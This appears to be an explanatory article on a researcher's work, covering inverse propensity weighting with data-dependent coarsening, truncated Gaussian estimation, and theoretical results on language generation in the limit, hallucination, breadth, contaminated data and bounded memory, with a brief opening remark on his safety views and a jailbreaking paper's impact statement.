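Stanford University lists the foundations and safety of generative AI among Mehrotra's research interests, and AI safety among his broader ones. Neither entry includes his view of the main dangers. "AI safety" can cover anything from chatbots making false statements to people losing control of very powerful systems, and researchers in the field disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

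The impact statement in the jailbreaking paper is the closest thing to a policy position under his name. It favours open research on vulnerabilities and more resources for protecting models. Seven people signed it, and five of them, including Mehrotra, listed an affiliation with a company that sold such protection, so it is weak evidence of what he would say on his own. It also deals only with research and publication, so someone could agree with all of it and either support or oppose strict laws on AI.

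Mehrotra's talks, posts and interviews contain no known statement on catastrophic risk from AI, regulation or a pause in development. Readers can't infer his views from his choice of research subjects, because people with very different views about the future of AI study the same subjects.

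## Theory of missing data and language generation

Mehrotra's work on missing data deals with existing records, such as old medical files, that a researcher can't go back and complete.

### Rare treatments and large weights

Suppose the records show who took a drug and how each person fared. If unconfoundedness holds, meaning that no unrecorded trait affects both treatment and outcome, a statistician can make up for the missing outcomes by weighting the observed ones. The weights come from the propensity score e(x), the probability that a person with characteristics x receives the treatment. Let t_i be 1 if person i received it and 0 if not, and let y_i be that person's outcome. With n people, the inverse propensity-weighted (IPW) estimate of the average treatment effect is

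(1/n) · Σ [ t_i·y_i / e(x_i) − (1 − t_i)·y_i / (1 − e(x_i)) ].

A treated person with a propensity score of 0.01 gets a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. Only about one in 100 similar people receives the treatment, so that person represents all of them. The weighted estimate is right on average, but it depends heavily on a few people. In a study of 1,000 people with outcomes between −1 and 1, one such person can shift the estimate by up to 0.1 in either direction. The scores are usually estimated too, and if the statistician estimates this one at 0.005, the weight doubles to 200.

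A common remedy is to drop everyone whose score is close to 0 or 1. This makes the estimate steadier but leaves out part of the population. If a fraction ρ of people have extreme scores, the resulting error can be about as large as ρ, and more data won't reduce it.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2024), in *Smaller Confidence Intervals From IPW Estimators via Data-Dependent Coarsening*, group people with similar characteristics instead of dropping anyone, and give everyone in a group the group's average score. Suppose 100 patients aged 70 each have a score of 0.01 and 100 aged 69 each have a score of 0.49. The merged group has a score of 0.25, so each treated patient gets a weight of 4. About 50 of the 200 take the drug, and 49 of those are 69, so the estimate for the older patients comes almost entirely from the younger ones. This adds little error if a year of age barely affects the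 outcome.

The authors therefore assume that expected outcomes change by at most L for each unit of distance between two people's characteristics. They also assume that the people with extreme scores fall into a few small, well-separated clusters, with enough ordinary people close by. Their algorithm forms the groups using half of the data and computes the estimate from the other half. It puts only part of each ordinary neighbour's weight into a merged group, which limits the distortion. The typical error, which determines the width of the confidence interval, is then at most a constant times

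ε + ραL + 1/√(nβ),

where ε is the largest error in the propensity scores, α is the width of a cluster, and a score counts as extreme if e(x)(1 − e(x)) is below β. If 10% of people have extreme scores and outcomes vary by at most 0.05 within a cluster, the middle term is 0.005. The corresponding term for dropping people is 0.1, ignoring constants.

The middle term doesn't shrink as the study grows, but Kalavasis and colleagues proved that no method can do much better under the same assumptions. They also proved that the groups have to depend on the data, because any grouping fixed in advance does badly on some population where ordinary weighting does well. The weak point in practice is the assumption that similar people have similar outcomes, which is hardest to check where treated patients are rarest.

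Some datasets are missing whole cases. In 1760, for example, Daniel Bernoulli used figures on smallpox survivors to estimate how much longer people would live without the disease. *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2024) gave the first algorithm that recovers any Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in any number of dimensions) when an unknown rule of limited complexity has removed some of the samples but left at least a fixed share. If the rule is a single linear cut-off or a range for each variable, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of variables and the accuracy required.

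### Generating without identifying

Language generation in the limit is a game between an adversary and an algorithm. Both know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, each of which is an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly chooses a target language K from the list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, but every string in K must eventually appear. After each one, the algorithm outputs a string of its own. It succeeds if, from some finite point on, every output belongs to K and has not yet appeared among the examples. The algorithm gets no feedback on whether its outputs are valid, and it need not know when it has reached that point.

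Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) introduced this model in *Language Generation in the Limit* and proved its first theorem, that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because success is much rarer in an older game, introduced by E. Mark Gold in 1967, in which the algorithm has to name the target. Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which lists allow success in Gold's game, and most interesting ones do not. No algorithm can identify even the regular languages in this game, although they are simple patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

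Generation is easier because the algorithm can draw its strings from a subset of the target language. At step n, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm looks at the first n candidates and discards any that lack a string it has seen. It then keeps only those contained in every remaining candidate earlier in the list. The languages it keeps form a chain, each contained in the previous one, and the algorithm outputs a new string from the last.

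This works because every language before K on the list either contains all of K or lacks one of K's strings, which the adversary will eventually reveal. Only finitely many languages come before K, so after a finite time, those still consistent with the revealed strings all contain K, and K is in the chain permanently. Every language after K in the chain is a subset of K, so the outputs are valid.

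The drawback is that the algorithm may generate from smaller and smaller parts of K as the chain grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

### Hallucination and breadth

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, which appeared at the theory conference STOC in 2025, Kalavasis and colleagues showed that for most lists of languages, no generator in a very large class can both avoid hallucination (output outside the target language K) and achieve breadth (coverage of all of K). They replaced the adversary's ordering with independent random draws from K. As the number of draws grows, the probability that the generator can output an invalid or already seen string must go to zero, and the probability that it can output every unseen string in K must go to one. The impossibility result applies to any list of languages that is impossible to identify.

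The class contains every generator for which a program can determine whether the generator could output a given string. This includes any system that builds text one fragment at a time using finite computation for each fragment, as large language models do. It also includes models that call other software, such as a code interpreter.

The proof shows why the condition is needed. Suppose a generator could produce exactly the unseen strings of K. One could then check, for any string, whether the generator can produce it. If it can't, and the string is not among the examples, the string is invalid. The generator would thus provide labelled invalid strings, and Gold had shown that an algorithm can identify the target from any countable list when given both valid and invalid examples. This contradicts the assumption that identification was impossible.

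If the learner sees invalid strings, labelled as such, as well as valid ones, it can achieve full breadth without hallucination for every countable list.

A simple example shows what goes wrong without them. Let the target be either all positive integers or all positive integers except one unknown integer i. An algorithm can easily generate valid numbers by outputting, at step n, a number larger than n and every number it has seen. From step i onwards, its outputs are all above i, so they are valid whichever target the adversary chose.

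Full coverage is impossible. Suppose the algorithm has seen every number up to 1,000 except 7. The target may exclude 7, or 7 may not have come up yet, and no finite sample can show which. An adversary can exploit this by withholding 7 while revealing everything else. If the algorithm never settles on leaving 7 out, it fails on the target that excludes 7. If it does leave 7 out, the adversary reveals 7 and withholds a larger number. Repeating this forever reveals every positive integer, so the target is the full set, and the algorithm has wrongly left out a number infinitely many times.

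A weaker goal, approximate breadth, is still attainable here. It requires the generator to produce no invalid strings and to miss only finitely many valid ones. A generator that can produce any integer above n after seeing n examples achieves this. Once n reaches i, everything it can produce is valid, and it misses at most the numbers up to n.

In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) determined exactly when each goal is possible, with no restriction on the type of generator. Full breadth requires Angluin's condition for identification, which is that every language L on the list must have a finite subset, called a tell-tale, that is not contained in any proper subset of L on the list. In the example, the set of all positive integers has no tell-tale, because for any finite set of positive integers, the list includes a language that contains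 that set but leaves out some other number. Approximate breadth requires only a weaker condition, under which a proper subset of L on the list may contain the tell-tale if it is missing only finitely many strings of L. The example meets this condition because each proper subset is missing only one number.

This helps only in limited cases, since the regular languages fail the weaker condition too. It also doesn't extend to stable generators, whose set of possible outputs eventually stays fixed. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a stable generator can achieve approximate breadth only where identification is possible. The generator above is not stable, because it keeps raising its cut-off. A stable generator in the same example would have to fix its set for good while the excluded integer might still be in it.

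Mehrotra's group shares the credit for these results with Charikar and Pabbaraju. The integer example comes from their 2024 paper, *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, which independently proved that validity and breadth conflict. Their impossibility result was stronger in one respect, because it used a less demanding definition of breadth. It held for every generator, but at first only for one particular list of languages. Both teams then extended this result and independently arrived at the weaker condition at about the same time.

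### Contaminated data and limited memory

The original game assumes perfect examples, but real training text contains mistakes and leaves out most of what people could validly write. In *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (COLT 2026), Mehrotra and colleagues proved that generation remains possible for every countable list if and only if the fraction of contaminated examples converges to zero. The number of errors can still be infinite. If the examples at perfect-square positions are wrong, the first million examples contain 1,000 errors (0.1%), the first 100 million contain 10,000 (0.01%), and the rate keeps falling toward zero.

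A steady error rate, by contrast, can force any generator to keep making mistakes. Suppose all strings are divided into 100 infinite classes, and each of 100 candidate languages leaves out a different one. If the adversary shows all the classes equally often, the stream fits every candidate with an error rate of about 1%. Any generator's outputs must fall into at least one class infinitely often, and the outputs in that class are all invalid if the target is the language that leaves it out.

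A wrong example can make the true target look inconsistent, so the algorithm for a falling error rate ranks the candidates and demotes one, rather than discarding it, whenever too many examples contradict it. The algorithm demotes the target only finitely many times but keeps demoting unsuitable candidates.

Contamination is more harmful when the generator must also cover a substantial part of the target. Kleinberg and Fan Wei had introduced density as a measure of coverage in 2025. If the target is the positive integers and a generator outputs the multiples of 4, its density is 1/4. For every countable list, some generator achieves a density of at least 1/8 on clean data, and Mehrotra and colleagues showed that the same figure holds with finitely many errors and omissions. If there are infinitely many, however rare, no generator can achieve a positive density for some lists.

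Coverage becomes possible again if the adversary has to present easier strings before harder ones. Specifically, the strings are ranked by difficulty, and the nth example, if valid, must be among the first M·n strings of the target. If the error rate also falls to zero, a generator can maintain a set of possible outputs that covers nearly 1/M of the target. Mehrotra and his coauthors suggested that this might help explain how language models learn from messy web text, since developers often put easier material first. This is speculative, because the error rate of web text may not fall towards zero as a developer collects more of it.

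*On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* proves that a generator with no memory, which knows only the current example and not how many came before, can still succeed for every countable list of languages under two conditions. The adversary may not repeat any string infinitely often, since it could otherwise use one example to force the same mistake forever. The generator must also output an infinite set of strings each time, because without memory it can't tell whether any single string has already appeared.

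Coverage suffers much more. No positive density is possible for countable lists in general, so the authors turned to finite ones. With k languages, a generator without memory can guarantee a density of

1 / C(k − 1, ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋)

at infinitely many steps, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For five languages, that is 1/6. Remembering the most recent examples does not improve the guarantee, even if there are a million of them, because the adversary can fill the gaps between informative examples with long runs of uninformative ones. But if the generator can choose which examples to keep, storing one raises the guarantee to 1/3, storing two raises it to 1/2, and storing three allows full coverage. Each stored example rules out at least one wrong candidate.

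### From the formal game to real models

None of these theorems implies that a chatbot must give false answers. As Kalavasis and colleagues note, a model that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates. Full breadth requires a generator to be able to produce every valid string, which nobody needs from a chatbot. The theorems on density are closer to what users want, and show that a generator can avoid errors in the long run and still cover a sizable fraction of a language.

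That long run has no fixed length. In the version with random examples, the chance that the generator is still at fault after n of them can fall as fast as C·e^(−cn), but C and c depend on the unknown target and on how often each string appears, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how much text is enough. In a separate result that comes closer to predicting an error rate, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala showed that, under certain assumptions, a model whose probabilities match real frequencies must hallucinate at a rate close to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data.

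The target language also never changes, whereas a sentence about who is prime minister can be true one year and false the next. The basic game has no prompts, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed how to add them, and Kalavasis and colleagues wrote that most of their results extend in the same way.

A larger gap is that the mathematics doesn't connect K with truth. The authors suggest thinking of K as the facts of the world, but the proofs work equally well if K is the set of grammatical sentences or of programs that run. They also use "hallucination" more narrowly than many users do, reserving it for plausible false statements of unclear origin. They don't count it as a hallucination when a model repeats a falsehood from its training data or gets a sum wrong.

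Mehrotra and his coauthors have acknowledged much of this. In slides for a May 2025 talk, *Inherent Trade-offs in Language Generation*, Mehrotra, Kalavasis and Velegkas (2025) listed computation and next-word prediction among the important details that the model leaves out. In their slides for STOC a month later, they added that such omissions seriously limit what positive results imply about real systems. They argued that negative results are safer, because if a generator fails even in the idealised game, the missing details are not the source of the difficulty. This is a good argument against expecting a larger model or more computing power to remove the conflict, but it is weaker against changes that give the learner new information.

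In the May talk, Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that for most interesting collections of languages, language models cannot achieve breadth without hallucinating. But the STOC paper describes its impossibility theorem as "*not* a dead end", because invalid examples remove the obstacle. Developers supply something similar when they train a model on people's judgments of good and bad answers, and the talk suggested that the theorem may explain why this helps. It left open whether developers could extract useful negative examples from ordinary data.

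The impossibility theorem therefore applies most directly to a model trained only on existing text. A finished chatbot has also been trained on feedback about bad answers, but far less than the positive theorem requires, because that theorem assumes labelled strings that eventually cover every possible mistake. The theory gives a reason to expect feedback to reduce hallucination without a corresponding loss in the range of text a model can generate, but not a way to predict how often a particular chatbot will hallucinate.
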